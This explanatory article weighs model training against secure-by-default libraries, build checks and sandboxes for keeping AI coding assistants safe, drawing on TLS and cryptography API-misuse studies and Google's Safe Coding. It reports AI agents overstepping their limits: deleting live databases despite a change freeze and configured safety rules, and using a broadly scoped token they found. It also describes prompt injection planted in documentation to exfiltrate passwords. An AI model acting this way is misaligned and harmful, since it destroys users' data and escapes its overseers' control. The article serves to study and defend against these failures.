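# AI coding assistants: should safety lie in the model or in secure-by-default tools around it?

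## What coding assistants do and where safeguards can be placed

An AI coding assistant is an AI model together with a program that lets it write code, read files and run commands. Examples include GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. A developer describes a change in ordinary language, and the assistant writes the code, tests it and corrects it. The tooling around the assistant is everything that shapes or checks its work: programming languages, libraries of ready-made code, automatic checks, and limits on what the assistant can access. Engineers and researchers disagree about how much safety should depend on the model and how much on the tooling.

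Early assistants only completed lines of code. In *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a survey of programming by plain-language request, Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) distinguish six levels of autonomy by what the assistant may do without permission. At level 0 it suggests the next words and the developer accepts or rejects them. At level 1 it writes fragments for the developer to copy, and at level 2 it proposes edits across several files. From level 3 up it runs commands and installs packages, so a mistake can damage the developer's machine. At level 4 it works through a whole task and a person reviews only the result, and at level 5 it starts maintenance work by itself under a general policy. The levels describe how an assistant is used, so the same one can work at level 2 for a cautious developer and at level 4 when it runs unattended in the cloud.

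### How much code assistants write

The most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and uses them heavily. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, the company said that Claude wrote more than 90% of its code contributions in September, according to Montoro's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026). It also said that its average engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic repeated both numbers in an amended filing on 2 November, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

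It is less clear what these numbers measure. Montoro points out that Anthropic does not define a "contribution", which could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes, and does not say how much of the code goes into use without human edits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude's share of the code in Anthropic's production software rose from the low single digits in February 2025 to above 80% by May 2026. The Decoder reported that the company's leadership already put the share above 90% at that time when scripts and experimental code were included, so the step from 80% to 90% may come partly from a wider count.

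Anthropic is probably an extreme case, but assistant use is also growing outside the AI companies. Anthropic reports that the share of projects on GitHub, a large code-sharing site, with signs of assistant activity has more than doubled since late 2025, although this doesn't show how large the share is. Growing use particularly affects the rule that a person must read every line. At Anthropic, where engineers now mostly direct and review, that rule means far more reading than it did in 2024.

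### Insecure code and harmful actions

A coding assistant can do harm by writing insecure code or by taking a harmful action while it works, such as deleting a database. Insecure code has a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the program's owner never meant to allow. The program can work and go into use with this flaw, which usually does no damage until an attacker finds it, so the owner has some time to find it first. A harmful action can do all its damage within seconds, without an attacker.

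Jha and colleagues attribute insecure code to how models are trained. Model developers reward code that runs and meets the request as worded, and people seldom mention security in their requests. The survey cites an audit of 200 applications that people had built largely with assistants. More than 90% had at least one vulnerability, most commonly in access control, which decides who may see or change what. The audit alone does not show that assistants do worse than people, who also write web applications with many flaws.

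The evidence on harmful actions consists mostly of individual cases. In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was trying out an assistant from the company Replit when it wiped a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, even though he had declared a freeze on all changes, Fortune (2025) reported from his posts. In September 2026, a Claude Code assistant deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, according to Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which are folder entries that point to another folder. A deletion that follows a junction can destroy files elsewhere. These cases show that such accidents happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often, since users have no reason to post about sessions in which nothing went wrong.

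### From a request to running software

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks a coding assistant to "add a login page, and charge customers through our payment service." The program around the model first assembles the context, which is the text the model will read. This includes the request, the relevant source files, perhaps notes from earlier sessions, and instruction files such as AGENTS.md, where the team writes standing rules for the project.

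The model then plans the change and writes code. It will use a library to reach the payment service rather than write everything from scratch. It uses the library through its API, the functions and settings that the library offers to other programs. (Online services also have APIs, which programs call over the network.) If the model leaves out a setting, the library applies the default.

To do anything beyond writing text, the model issues tool calls, such as requests to install a package, run a command or query the test database, and the surrounding program carries them out. The program also builds the software, runs the tests and returns any error messages to the model, which tries again. This loop is a large part of what makes assistants useful, but it tends to catch broken features more readily than security flaws. An ordinary test checks that a customer with the right password can log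 in, but no test checks that a stranger is kept out unless somebody has thought to write one.

Once the tests pass, the assistant submits its changes as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague can read before the changes become part of the shop's software. The new version then goes to a hosting platform, the company whose computers run the site and its database.

### What can go wrong on the login page

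The page has to look up the customer's name in the database. Databases take commands in a language called SQL, and a hurried programmer, human or not, might build the command by gluing text together:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '" + name + "'")
```

If a visitor types `anna`, the database looks for Anna. In an SQL injection attack, the visitor instead types something like `' OR '1'='1`. The first quotation mark ends the name early and the rest becomes part of the command, which now matches every user. Database libraries commonly offer a way to send the command and the name separately, so that the database never treats the name as part of the command.

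Cross-site scripting is the same mistake with the customer's browser in place of the database. Here the page reports a failed login:

```python
return "<p>No account for " + name + "</p>"
```

An attacker can send a customer a link that supplies a script as the name. The browser receives the script as part of the shop's page and runs it, and the script can then read the password as the customer types it.

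The payment service brings in a different kind of flaw. The shop's server contacts it over TLS (Transport Layer Security), the protocol that encrypts most traffic on the web. Encryption is worth little if the party at the other end is an impostor, so the payment service presents a certificate, a digital document that ties a host name to a cryptographic key. The shop's server is the client in this exchange, and it must make two checks on the certificate:

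1. An authority that the client trusts signed the certificate, either directly or through a chain of other certificates.
2. The certificate names the host that the client meant to reach, say `pay.example`.

The client needs to check both the certificate's signature and the name on it. If it doesn't check the signature, anyone can write a certificate that names `pay.example`. If it doesn't check the name, an attacker who owns `thief.example` can get a genuine certificate for it and present that instead. Either way, the connection opens and the traffic is encrypted, but an attacker in the middle can read the card numbers.

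Python's popular `requests` library makes both checks by default. In that respect it is secure by default, meaning that it is safe when a developer uses it in the simplest way. It also has an opt-out, `verify=False`, which is a setting that switches the safe default off. Developers are tempted to use it during testing, when the connection often fails because the test server has a certificate they made themselves. Setting `verify=False` makes the error go away. Human developers were leaving such settings in finished products long before coding assistants existed.

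### Prompt injection

David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, says SQL injection and cross-site scripting both happen because a system executes an attacker's data as instructions. Assistants are vulnerable to a newer variant called prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to make the assistant act against its user by hiding instructions in material it reads. For example, while working on the login page, the assistant might open a payment library's documentation and find a line telling it to send the project's passwords to some address.

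A model reads the request, the source files and the documentation as one stretch of text, and current models enforce no security boundary within it. The remedy for SQL injection, which is to send the database the command and the data separately, therefore does not work for prompt injection, as David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. He warns that developers may never fully prevent these attacks and should concentrate on limiting the damage. In programming, Jha and colleagues add, a filter cannot simply discard every instruction, because software documentation is full of legitimate ones, such as the commands for installing a package. A successful injection can make the assistant plant a vulnerability in the code or run a destructive command immediately.

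### Seven places for a safeguard

People can put safeguards in seven places between the request and the running site. In the table, static analysis means checking code for flaws without running it, and a linter is a light, fast tool for doing this. A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, networks and commands a program can reach.

| Place | Who controls it | Example from the login-page task |
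|---|---|---|
| The model's training | The model's developer | The model keeps the name out of the SQL command without a reminder |
| The model's instructions | The assistant's maker and the project team | A line in AGENTS.md forbids `verify=False` |
| Library and language | The library's and language's authors | A page template turns any script in a name into harmless text |
| Linter and build check | The project team | The build fails if static analysis finds `verify=False` |
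| Human review | The project team | A colleague reads the pull request |
| Sandbox | The assistant's maker or the project team | Commands reach the test database and nothing else |
| Hosting platform | The hosting company | A deletion becomes final only after a waiting period |

Training and instructions change what the model is likely to do. A build check or a sandbox works the same way whatever the model does, provided it is set up properly and the assistant cannot bypass it. Jha and colleagues found that most defences in the research literature rely on the model's judgement, even though the risk grows with the authority people give the assistant.

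An accident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, involved several of these places at once. On 24 April 2026 its assistant, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and backups with a single call to the hosting platform Railway, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. According to the founder, Jeremy Crane, whose account Information Age relays, the assistant was doing routine work in a test environment, ran into a problem with login credentials and deleted a storage volume to fix it. The deletion took nine seconds. The team had written safety rules into the project's configuration, and when Crane asked for an explanation, the model listed the rules it had broken. That suggests the rules had reached the model but did not stop it, though a model's later account of its own behaviour is poor evidence of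 the cause.

Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The assistant had found an access token, in effect a password for programs, on the user's machine. Railway offers tokens limited to a single project, but this one gave access to the whole account, and Abdelwahab concedes that the steps for creating a token did not make the right choice obvious. Railway's website gave users 48 hours to undo such a deletion, but its API deleted the data immediately. The company recovered the data and has since added the same 48-hour delay to the API. If the delay had been there from the start, the model's error would have caused PocketOS an interruption rather than a scare over three months of bookings. Such a delay would not protect against a vulnerability on a login page, however.

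A library can also block a destructive command. Prisma, which makes a widely used database library, now requires a human's consent for the most destructive commands when its software detects an assistant.

### Three views

On one view, safety belongs mainly in the model, and its developer should train it to write secure code without being asked and to stop before taking a destructive step. A well-trained model applies that training in every project, including old ones with poor libraries and no checks, and it can handle situations that no rule covers.

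The opposing view is that tools should make unsafe results hard to produce, whether a person or an AI writes the code. Madden (2026) takes this view in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a Prisma blog post that blames lost databases on the tools rather than the assistants.

Others want a layered defence, in which harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. They rely on the model where no rule fits and on the tooling to catch the model's mistakes, but they still have to decide how much work and money to put into each layer.

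## How human developers misused TLS and cryptography libraries

For more than a decade, researchers have studied API misuse, in which a developer's code calls a security library, compiles and runs, but loses the protection the library offers. These studies are relevant to coding assistants because they show how far a library's design can protect programmers from their own mistakes.

### Software that accepted false certificates

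In *The Most Dangerous Code in the World* (2012), Georgiev, Iyengar and colleagues tested certificate checks in programs other than web browsers. (They write SSL, the older name for TLS.) Their attacker controls the network, as the owner of a rogue Wi-Fi hotspot does, but cannot forge an authority's signature or steal the real server's key. The researchers diverted each program's connections to a server of their own, which presented several certificates:

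1. a certificate they had signed themselves, with the right host name;
2. a certificate they had signed themselves, with a wrong host name;
3. a genuine certificate from a trusted authority, but for the domain AllYourSSLAreBelongTo.us.

A sound program refuses all of these certificates. One that accepts the first isn't checking the signature properly, and one that accepts the third isn't checking the name. Whenever a program connected, the researchers read its source code or reverse-engineered it to find out why.

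Much of the software that failed handled money or passwords. It included Amazon's and PayPal's libraries for sending payment details from an online shop to the payment service, and most payment modules in the shopping carts osCommerce, ZenCart, Ubercart and PrestaShop. Amazon's Java library for its EC2 cloud servers failed, along with every program built on it. Apache Libcloud, another cloud library, accepted a certificate for `oogle.com` from a server that was supposed to be `google.com`. The Android app of Chase, a major US bank, would have given a customer's username and password to anyone running a malicious hotspot. The researchers do not count the programs that passed, so they give no failure rate.

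Most developers use a library such as OpenSSL for TLS, often through a second library that handles web requests. The SSL libraries were mostly correct. Georgiev and colleagues traced most of the flaws to developers' calls to these libraries, where they had misunderstood an option or a function's return value.

### cURL: a safe default overridden by mistake

cURL is a free tool and library for transferring data over networks, and many PHP programs use it. It has a separate option for each of the two certificate checks. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER` turns the signature check on or off. `CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST` controls the name check, and in 2012 it took three values. With 0 there was no check, with 1 the certificate had to contain a name but any name would do, and with 2 the name had to match the host.

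Both checks were on by default, with `VERIFYHOST` at 2. Amazon's PHP library for its Flexible Payments Service set them anyway:

```php
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYPEER, true);
curl_setopt($curlHandle, CURLOPT_SSL_VERIFYHOST, true);
```

PHP turns `true` into 1 here, so the second line made otherwise safe code unsafe by lowering the setting from 2 to 1. The signature check still worked, but an attacker with a genuine certificate for `thief.example` could pose as Amazon's payment service.

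An earlier version of PayPal's PHP library set both options to `FALSE`. In April 2012 PayPal changed both to `TRUE`, which restored the signature check but left the same flaw in the name check. ZenCart's module for PayPal payment notices instead set `VERIFYHOST` correctly to 2 but turned `VERIFYPEER` off, so an attacker could create a certificate with the right name.

cURL was therefore already secure by default, and developers who were trying to turn security on turned part of it off. Georgiev and colleagues nevertheless advise application developers to set the options explicitly, since defaults differ between libraries and between versions of the same library. That is a fair point about old versions of cURL, which did not check certificates by default. But explicit setting is just what Amazon and PayPal had done. It only helps a developer who knows the right value.

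### The maintainers' reply

cURL's safe default had itself been the result of an argument. In August 2002 Daniel Stenberg (2002), who leads the project, wrote on its mailing list that he did not want the tool to change its behaviour so drastically. Another participant, Cris Bailiff, thought that users should have to disable security deliberately because they almost never choose to enable it. Within days Stenberg wrote that he was slowly coming round, and that October cURL began checking certificates by default.

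Ten years later, Stenberg (2012) complained on the same list that the researchers had published their criticism without first sending a suggestion, a bug report or a patch. He added in a blog post, *libcurl claimed to be dangerous* (daniel.haxx.se, 2012), that the option had worked this way for over ten years without a single objection and that changing it could break existing programs. He also noted that all the examples of misuse came from PHP, and that the PHP layer on top of cURL could have been changed to reject `true`.

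The project changed the option anyway. Version 7.28.1, released on 20 November 2012, returned an error for the value 1 and kept the safe value 2. Stenberg explained in *Using APIs without reading docs* (2014) that cURL did not just treat 1 as 2 because a developer might write 1, see that it worked, and then run the program on a machine with an older cURL, where 1 still disabled the check.

Even this small repair broke other software. In a PHP bug report, blueness (2012) described web pages that had lost their first few characters. A PHP developer traced the fault to a function that sets a list of cURL options in order and stops at the first error. If `VERIFYHOST` had the value 1, PHP never set the options after it in the list. PHP then began converting `true` to 2 and showing the developer a notice. In 2019 cURL made 1 and 2 equivalent, so Amazon's line would now be harmless. In March of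 that year, hanno (2019) reported that PHP's manual still described the old meaning of 1.

Stenberg still denies that the API is to blame for disabled certificate checks. He has a good case where developers write `FALSE`, since they can hardly expect that to enable the checks, but a weak one where they write `true`. Amazon and PayPal both made that mistake, and according to curl's current documentation, the project dropped the old meaning of 1 because it frequently led to programmer mistakes.

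### Java and GnuTLS: checks that failed silently

In Java, the trouble lay in an interface that was unsafe unless the developer added something. Java's built-in TLS library, JSSE, offers a high-level interface for web connections and a lower-level one called `SSLSocketFactory`. The method that compared names in Java 6 began like this, in shortened form:

```java
if (algorithm != null && algorithm.length() != 0) {
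    // compare the certificate's name with the host name
}
```

The high-level interface sets `algorithm` to `HTTPS`, so the comparison takes place. `SSLSocketFactory` leaves the field empty, so the method skips the comparison and returns normally, as it does after a successful check. An unknown value such as `HTTTPS` would have caused an error instead.

Georgiev and colleagues suspect that Java's designers wanted to let other protocols supply their own rules for matching names. These rules differ between web, directory and mail connections, as the maintainer of a Perl TLS library explains in a comment under an article by Edge (2012), *Holes discovered in SSL certificate validation*. He says it took him some time to accept that a TLS library should still make the check easy. Developers using his library now name the protocol, and the library applies that protocol's rules.

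Java instead put a warning deep in a reference guide, and many developers evidently missed it. Apache HttpClient 3, for example, skipped the name check, and the communication libraries Axis 2 and XFire relied on it. Amazon's EC2 library in turn used XFire, so an EC2 customer could write faultless code and still connect to an impostor. HttpClient 4 added the name check, but years later Axis 2 and XFire still shipped with version 3 because the new version had a different architecture.

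The third case concerns Lynx, a text-only web browser that other programs often run in the background. It used the TLS library GnuTLS, roughly as follows:

```c
ret = gnutls_certificate_verify_peers2(session, &tls_status);
if (ret < 0) {
    /* read tls_status and report what is wrong */
}
```

The function returns a negative number if there is no certificate, but if the certificate is self-signed, it returns 0 and records the fault in `tls_status`. Lynx checked `tls_status` only after a negative number, so it never detected self-signed certificates. Its code contained a message for certificates from an unknown issuer, but the message could not appear when that was the problem. A function that refused the connection itself, without relying on the caller to interpret the result, would have prevented this.

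Edge argues that application developers share the blame, since testing a program against a few bad certificates is not difficult. The researchers agree that testing should have revealed most of these flaws. But if a developer finds the flaw in a program that uses XFire, the fix has to be made in a library that someone else maintains.

### Encryption in Android apps

Encryption requires a developer to make more decisions than a certificate check does. In *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications* (2013), Egele, Brumley and colleagues measured how often app developers get these decisions wrong. They downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's store in 2012 and built CryptoLint, a static analysis tool that traces the values in each encryption call back to their origin. CryptoLint finished analyzing 11,748 apps that used cryptographic functions, and 10,327 of them (88%) broke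 at least one of six rules.

The rule they broke most often concerns the handling of long messages. AES, the standard cipher, encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, so a longer message needs a "mode" that says how to treat successive blocks. Let `M[i]` be block number *i* of the message, `C[i]` the corresponding block of output, and `E` the encryption of one block with the secret key. Two of the modes are:

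```text
ECB:  C[i] = E(M[i])
CBC:  C[i] = E(M[i] XOR C[i-1]),  where C[0] is random
```

In ECB, equal message blocks always give equal output blocks. An attacker who knows that a message consists of either two identical blocks or two different ones can tell which by checking whether the output blocks match. With a sound method, the attacker can do no better than guess. CBC achieves this by combining each message block bit by bit (XOR) with the previous output block before encrypting it, using a random value for the first block.

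Java developers who wrote `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` chose a strong cipher but unknowingly got ECB mode, because the library defaulted to it. This happened in 5,656 apps. In another 2,000, developers specified ECB explicitly.

CBC had a safe default, since the library picked a random starting value if the developer supplied none. But 1,932 apps supplied a constant, which removed the randomness, much as Amazon's `true` disabled the name check. And 3,644 apps used a constant key, which anybody who downloads the app can extract, so changing the default mode would not have helped them.

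In the study, 3,033 apps broke only the rule against ECB. If Java had not offered ECB and developers had otherwise done the same, the share of apps with some misuse would, by a rough estimate, have fallen from 88% to about 62%. Changing only the default might have helped less, since some of those apps may have specified ECB explicitly.

The 88% is best read as the share of apps that departed from good practice, because breaking a rule does not always create a weakness that an attacker can use. Egele and colleagues confirmed some cases by hand, but they could not do this for thousands of apps. In one case, a bookmark manager with at least a million installations stored the user's Google password encrypted with a constant key, and they decrypted it easily. Later studies reported misuse in 87% to 96% of Android apps that use cryptography, but Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues (2022) point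 out in *To Fix or Not to Fix* that these studies had not examined how valid or severe the findings were.

One of the hand-checked apps, an open-source password manager, shows how hard it was to follow good practice. Over two years, its developer switched from ECB to CBC with a constant starting value, then made the value random but generated it with Java's ordinary random number generator instead of the secure one.

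### An experiment with five libraries

Surveys of finished programs cannot separate the effect of a library from the skill of the people who chose it. In *Comparing the Usability of Cryptographic APIs* (2017), Acar, Backes and colleagues therefore randomly assigned one of five libraries to each of 256 Python developers from GitHub. PyCrypto was the most popular library, and M2Crypto gave access to OpenSSL. The other three, cryptography.io, Keyczar and PyNaCl, were designed to be easy to use safely, mainly by giving developers fewer choices.

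Some participants worked on symmetric encryption, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt data. The others worked on asymmetric encryption, which uses a public key to encrypt and a private key to decrypt, and also had to write a certificate check. The researchers judged whether each solution worked and, if it did, whether it was secure.

They report the differences as odds ratios, with PyCrypto as the baseline. Odds are the number of successes per failure. If one PyCrypto solution in five were secure, the odds would be 1 to 4, and an odds ratio of 19 would raise them to nearly 5 to 1, which means that about 83% of solutions would be secure. These are the results for symmetric encryption:

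| Library | Designed for ease of use | Odds ratio, working code | Odds ratio, secure code among working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCrypto | No | 1 | 1 |
| M2Crypto | No | 0.26 | 2.20 (not significant) |
| cryptography.io | Yes | 1.68 (not significant) | 19.34 |
| Keyczar | Yes | 0.10 | 24.54 |
| PyNaCl | Yes | 1.58 (not significant) | 11.29 |

All three simplified libraries did far better on security, but cryptography.io lost almost all of its advantage in the asymmetric tasks. This library has a simple layer called "recipes" and a detailed one called "hazmat", for hazardous materials. The symmetric tasks mostly needed the simple layer, but developers had to use the detailed layer, which has many settings, for the asymmetric ones. Acar and colleagues think this explains the drop, and it fits the idea that developers make fewer mistakes when they have fewer choices.

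Keyczar had the best security score but was the hardest to use. Across both kinds of encryption, its users produced only 23 working solutions, 18 of them secure. The documentation was poor, and the library offered no supported way to create a key within a program. The odds ratio of 24.54 probably overstates the library's security, because it covers only working solutions, and the few people who produced them may have been unusually able. Developers who give up on such a library may well turn to something like PyCrypto, which participants preferred but which did badly on security.

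Documentation also affected security. Eleven PyCrypto users chose DES, an obsolete cipher, and nine of them named blog posts or answers on the forum Stack Overflow that contained insecure code. Developers had good reason to copy code, because copied code was more likely to work (odds ratio 3.29).

Participants did worst on the certificate check. Only 22.4% of those who attempted the asymmetric tasks produced a working check, and none of those checks was secure. The task was hard because three of the five libraries did not directly support it, but the result shows what happens when a library leaves this check to the application, as `SSLSocketFactory` did.

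In 78 of 396 tasks (19.7%), participants believed their code was secure when it was not, so asking them would not have revealed the problem. Developers with more years of Python experience did not write noticeably more secure code.

### Developers who did not think of security

Acar and colleagues had told their participants that the software would protect people in dangerous places. In everyday work, people often request code without mentioning security, as in the online shop's request to "add a login page". *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues, 2017) tested what developers do then. The researchers gave 20 computer science students up to a working day to build the registration and login code for a social network. Instead of storing each password itself, a site should store its hash, a scrambled value from which a thief cannot easily recover the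 password. The researchers told half the students to store passwords securely and the other half that the study was about the usability of Java frameworks.

The students who were given no instructions about security stored the passwords in plain text. *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018) enlarged the study to 40 students. Of the 20 who were told to store passwords securely, 14 at least tried to, compared with 2 of the 20 who were not told to.

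Lack of knowledge was not the main obstacle. Some students in the first study understood secure storage well but did not apply it, while others knew little and still produced a secure solution. Students are imperfect stand-ins for professionals, but Naiakshina and colleagues cite an experiment with GitHub users in which professional developers did no better than students on security.

Half of the students in the 2017 study worked with Spring, a framework that includes a ready-made tool for hashing passwords. The tool is opt-in, so it did not help students who never thought to look for it. The researchers looked for a framework that protects passwords unless the developer opts out and found none. They suspect that one would be very hard to build, because a program can store any text and the framework cannot easily identify which text is a password. Secure defaults are easier to build into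 a TLS library, because a developer who opens a TLS connection has already called the code that can check the certificate.

### Why developers switch safe defaults off

The developers at Amazon overrode a safe default by accident, but many others did so on purpose. Georgiev and colleagues found that switching off certificate checks seemed to be developers' preferred fix for any problem with SSL. On one forum, a programmer thanked the writer of a tutorial on disabling the checks, saying it had solved the biggest problem in his project. The Chase app replaced Android's certificate check with code that returned without checking anything. The researchers guess that somebody added it temporarily during development.

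Developers still turn off certificate checks. In February 2025 Stenberg searched GitHub for code that disables cURL's check of certificate signatures. He reported in *disabling cert checks* that one spelling matched some 140,000 repositories and another gave 153,000 further matches. Some of this code is harmless, for example because it runs only under certain conditions or checks the certificate in another way. In 2024, security advisories reported the same problem in finished products, including Google's Nest devices and the office software Collabora Online.

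These counts are weak evidence of how well the default works. A program that relies on the default contains no line about certificate checks, so a search for such lines misses it. None of these studies compared results before and after changing a single default. The experiment by Acar and colleagues comes closest, but the libraries it compared also differed in documentation and features.

Developers who switch the check off usually have a real problem to solve, such as a test server with a home-made certificate or a device with no list of trusted authorities. One reader of Stenberg's post had worked on such a device. It had to reach servers at internal addresses that their certificates did not name, and his team disabled both checks because customers needed the product to work. For test servers, Georgiev and colleagues recommend a temporary list of trusted authorities that includes the one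 behind the test certificate. This takes more work than typing `FALSE`, but the program can keep its checks on, and developers don't have to remember to turn them back on before the product ships.

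## The case for putting safety in the tools

Amazon's and PayPal's developers each misused a particular library option. In *Safe Coding* (2025), Christoph Kern, a security engineer at Google, argues more generally that development environments make it too easy for well-meaning developers to create serious vulnerabilities, and that neither training nor hunting for bugs afterwards has reduced them enough. He would move the responsibility for preventing them from individual developers to the languages, libraries and frameworks they use.

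Kern's argument starts from what he calls a risky operation, which is safe only if the programmer has ensured some condition beforehand. For example, sending a command to a database is safe only if no part of the command comes from an attacker. Suppose a function called `getWidgetsBy` inserts its argument directly into an SQL command, and developers call it throughout a large program. Each developer has to know where the argument came from, which may depend on code that a colleague wrote in another file.

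Even a developer who knows the rule will sometimes make a mistake, and an attacker may need only one. If a developer handles each risky line correctly 99.9% of the time, and mistakes are independent, the chance of handling 1,000 such lines without a mistake is 0.999^1000, or about 37%.

Some rules also defeat careful people. In one of Kern's examples, a function in the language C adds two numbers, having checked that neither is negative, and uses the sum as a position in a list of 42 items. In shortened form:

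```c
int idx = base + off;
if (idx < 0) return -2;
if (idx >= 42) return -3;
return a[idx];
```

If `base` is the largest number the program can store, the sum is too big and typically wraps round to a negative number, which the second line is meant to catch. But the C standard lets a compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions, assume that this never happens. The second line is redundant under that assumption, so the widely used compiler gcc removes it. The program then reads memory outside the list, even though its author wrote a check for this case.

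### How Safe Coding works

Safe Coding is Google's practice of keeping risky operations out of ordinary code. It relies on types, the labels that tell a compiler what kind of value it is dealing with, such as a number or a piece of text. For SQL it works like this:

1. The organisation bans the risky operation. The build fails wherever ordinary code sends plain text to the database as a command.
2. Security experts define a safe type, `TrustedSqlString`, for text that can safely serve as a command. They also write a replacement for the banned operation that accepts only this type.
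3. Only a few reviewed functions, called builders, can create a value of the safe type. The SQL builder accepts only text that developers have written into the source code, so a customer's name has to reach the database separately.
4. The compiler rejects any code that passes the replacement operation something else.

A developer who needs the risky operation can ask the experts for an exception. They review the whole module and, if they are satisfied, add it to a central list.

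The experts read only a small part of the program, but the guarantee covers all of it. The builder can make a `TrustedSqlString` only from text in the source code, which no attacker wrote, or by joining existing `TrustedSqlString` values. Joining safe pieces gives another safe piece, so every value of that type is safe, however many pieces it contains. The database operation accepts only this type, so an attacker's text cannot become part of a command.

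Kern takes this way of reasoning from formal verification, in which people prove mathematically that software is correct. The notation `{P} S {Q}` means that if condition P holds before the code S runs, Q holds afterwards. Someone has to show that P holds at every call to a risky function. Safe Coding makes P a property of the type, so the compiler's ordinary type check covers all the calls. The experts still have to convince themselves that the builders are correct, usually by careful argument rather than formal proof.

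### A line that does not compile

Wang, Bangert and Kern, in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* (2021), describe how Google applied the method to cross-site scripting in the browser, under the name API hardening. Take the failed-login message on the online shop's login page, written this time in TypeScript, a version of the browser language JavaScript that has types:

```ts
message.innerHTML = "<p>No account for " + name + "</p>";
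```

Assigning text to `innerHTML` makes the browser read it as HTML, the language of web pages, which can contain code. An attacker could supply this as the name:

```html
<img src="x" onerror="stealPassword()">
```

The browser fails to load an image called `x` and then runs the attacker's function.

Google's checker, which is part of the compiler, rejects the assignment. It rejects every assignment to `innerHTML`, even a harmless one, because tracing where `name` came from would often mean following it through servers and databases. It does use types to avoid some false alarms, for instance by letting developers set an image's address but not a script's.

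A safe replacement, with function names modelled on Google's, looks like this:

```ts
safeSetInnerHtml(message,
  SafeHtml.sanitize("<p>No account for " + name + "</p>"));
```

`SafeHtml.sanitize` is a builder. It strips out anything that could run code, here the `onerror` attribute, and returns a `SafeHtml` value. If the developer passes the text directly instead, the compiler reports a type error.

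Sanitizing has to be cautious, so it sometimes removes things the developer wanted. Other builders accept fixed text from the source code, or fill in page templates and neutralise whatever the customer typed. One kind of builder, meant as a last resort, turns any text into a safe value, but the checker also bans it unless a security expert has approved the file. When a build fails, Google's tools try to suggest a fix with the error message, so developers learn about the safe function when they need it.

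### Results and costs at Google

Wang and colleagues first examined one of Google's most actively developed web applications. It had 10 reported browser-side scripting flaws in the year before it adopted API hardening, 2 in the year of the change and 1 in the year after. If the underlying rate had stayed the same, there would have been about a 1 in 170 chance that at least 10 of the 11 flaws from the years before and after the change came in the earlier year.

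Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the data are observational, so other causes are possible. The team was among the first to follow the new practices strictly, so it may have cared more about security than most teams. It also spent about a year reworking its code and could have removed flaws in other ways during that time.

The company-wide figures provide limited support. Google began making the checks compulsory for all its JavaScript code in early 2018, and browser-side scripting flaws then made up a falling share of the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders reported. Other security measures may have contributed to that fall. But a growing share of the remaining scripting flaws came from old code that did not use the safe functions, even as the amount of such code shrank, as one would expect if the functions were preventing flaws in new code.

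Google limited the work by automatically exempting existing violations, so that old code still compiled, and removing them over time. By the end of 2020, less than 1% of its more than one million JavaScript files had an exemption from any of the checks, although that could still mean thousands of files. Security experts had to review fewer than 0.1% of the JavaScript changes that developers submitted. Over five months early in the rollout, they received fewer than eight requests a week on average. Most of the work fell to teams with a lot of old code. In the application that Wang and colleagues studied, a few tens of engineers needed that year to clean up most of the old code.

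In more recent results, Kern reports that hundreds of complex web applications built on the hardened frameworks have together averaged less than one report of cross-site scripting a year. Google Photos, which has used the frameworks from the start, has never had one. For more than a decade, nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in any of the hundreds of applications that use the safe database interface. These are counts of reports rather than of flaws, and they come from Google, which designed the method. However, Google has paid outsiders millions of dollars for finding cross-site scripting flaws in its products, so people have had good reason to look.

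### Trusted Types: the same check in the browser

Trusted Types, a web standard that grew out of API hardening, moves the check from the compiler to the browser. As Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz explain in *Adopting Trusted Types in Production Web Frameworks to Prevent DOM-Based Cross-Site Scripting* (2021), a website turns the rule on by sending an instruction with the page. Browsers that support the standard then raise an error when code assigns plain text to `innerHTML`. They accept only values that come from a policy, a set of functions that the developers have registered for the purpose.

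This also covers code from outside suppliers, which the website's owner may be unable to change. A report-only mode records violations without blocking anything, so a team can find them before it enforces the rule. One drawback, though less serious than a stolen password, is that the error appears only when the offending line runs, so if no test reaches that line, a customer may be the first to see the broken page.

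Developers can also defeat the rule with a single line:

```js
trustedTypes.createPolicy("default", { createHTML: text => text });
```

The browser applies the policy named "default" to any text that no other policy has handled. This one returns the text unchanged, which removes both the errors about HTML and the protection, much as with `verify=False`.

By 2021, the code editor Visual Studio Code and several web libraries already used Trusted Types. Wang, Guðmundsson and Kotowicz adapted Angular, a popular web application framework, to work with Trusted Types. While doing so, they found and fixed a new vulnerability in Angular.

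### Memory-safe languages and Android

A programming language can build in the same kind of protection. C and C++ leave it to the programmer to make sure that a program uses only memory that belongs to it and that it hasn't already released. Mistakes can let attackers run their own code. According to BSSw, a website on scientific software, six of the 25 entries in CWE's 2025 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses are such memory errors.

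The programming language Rust prevents most memory errors. It checks a position in a list against the list's length before reading, and its compiler rejects code that might use memory after releasing it. Developers can still perform risky operations, but only inside blocks marked `unsafe`, which reviewers can find easily.

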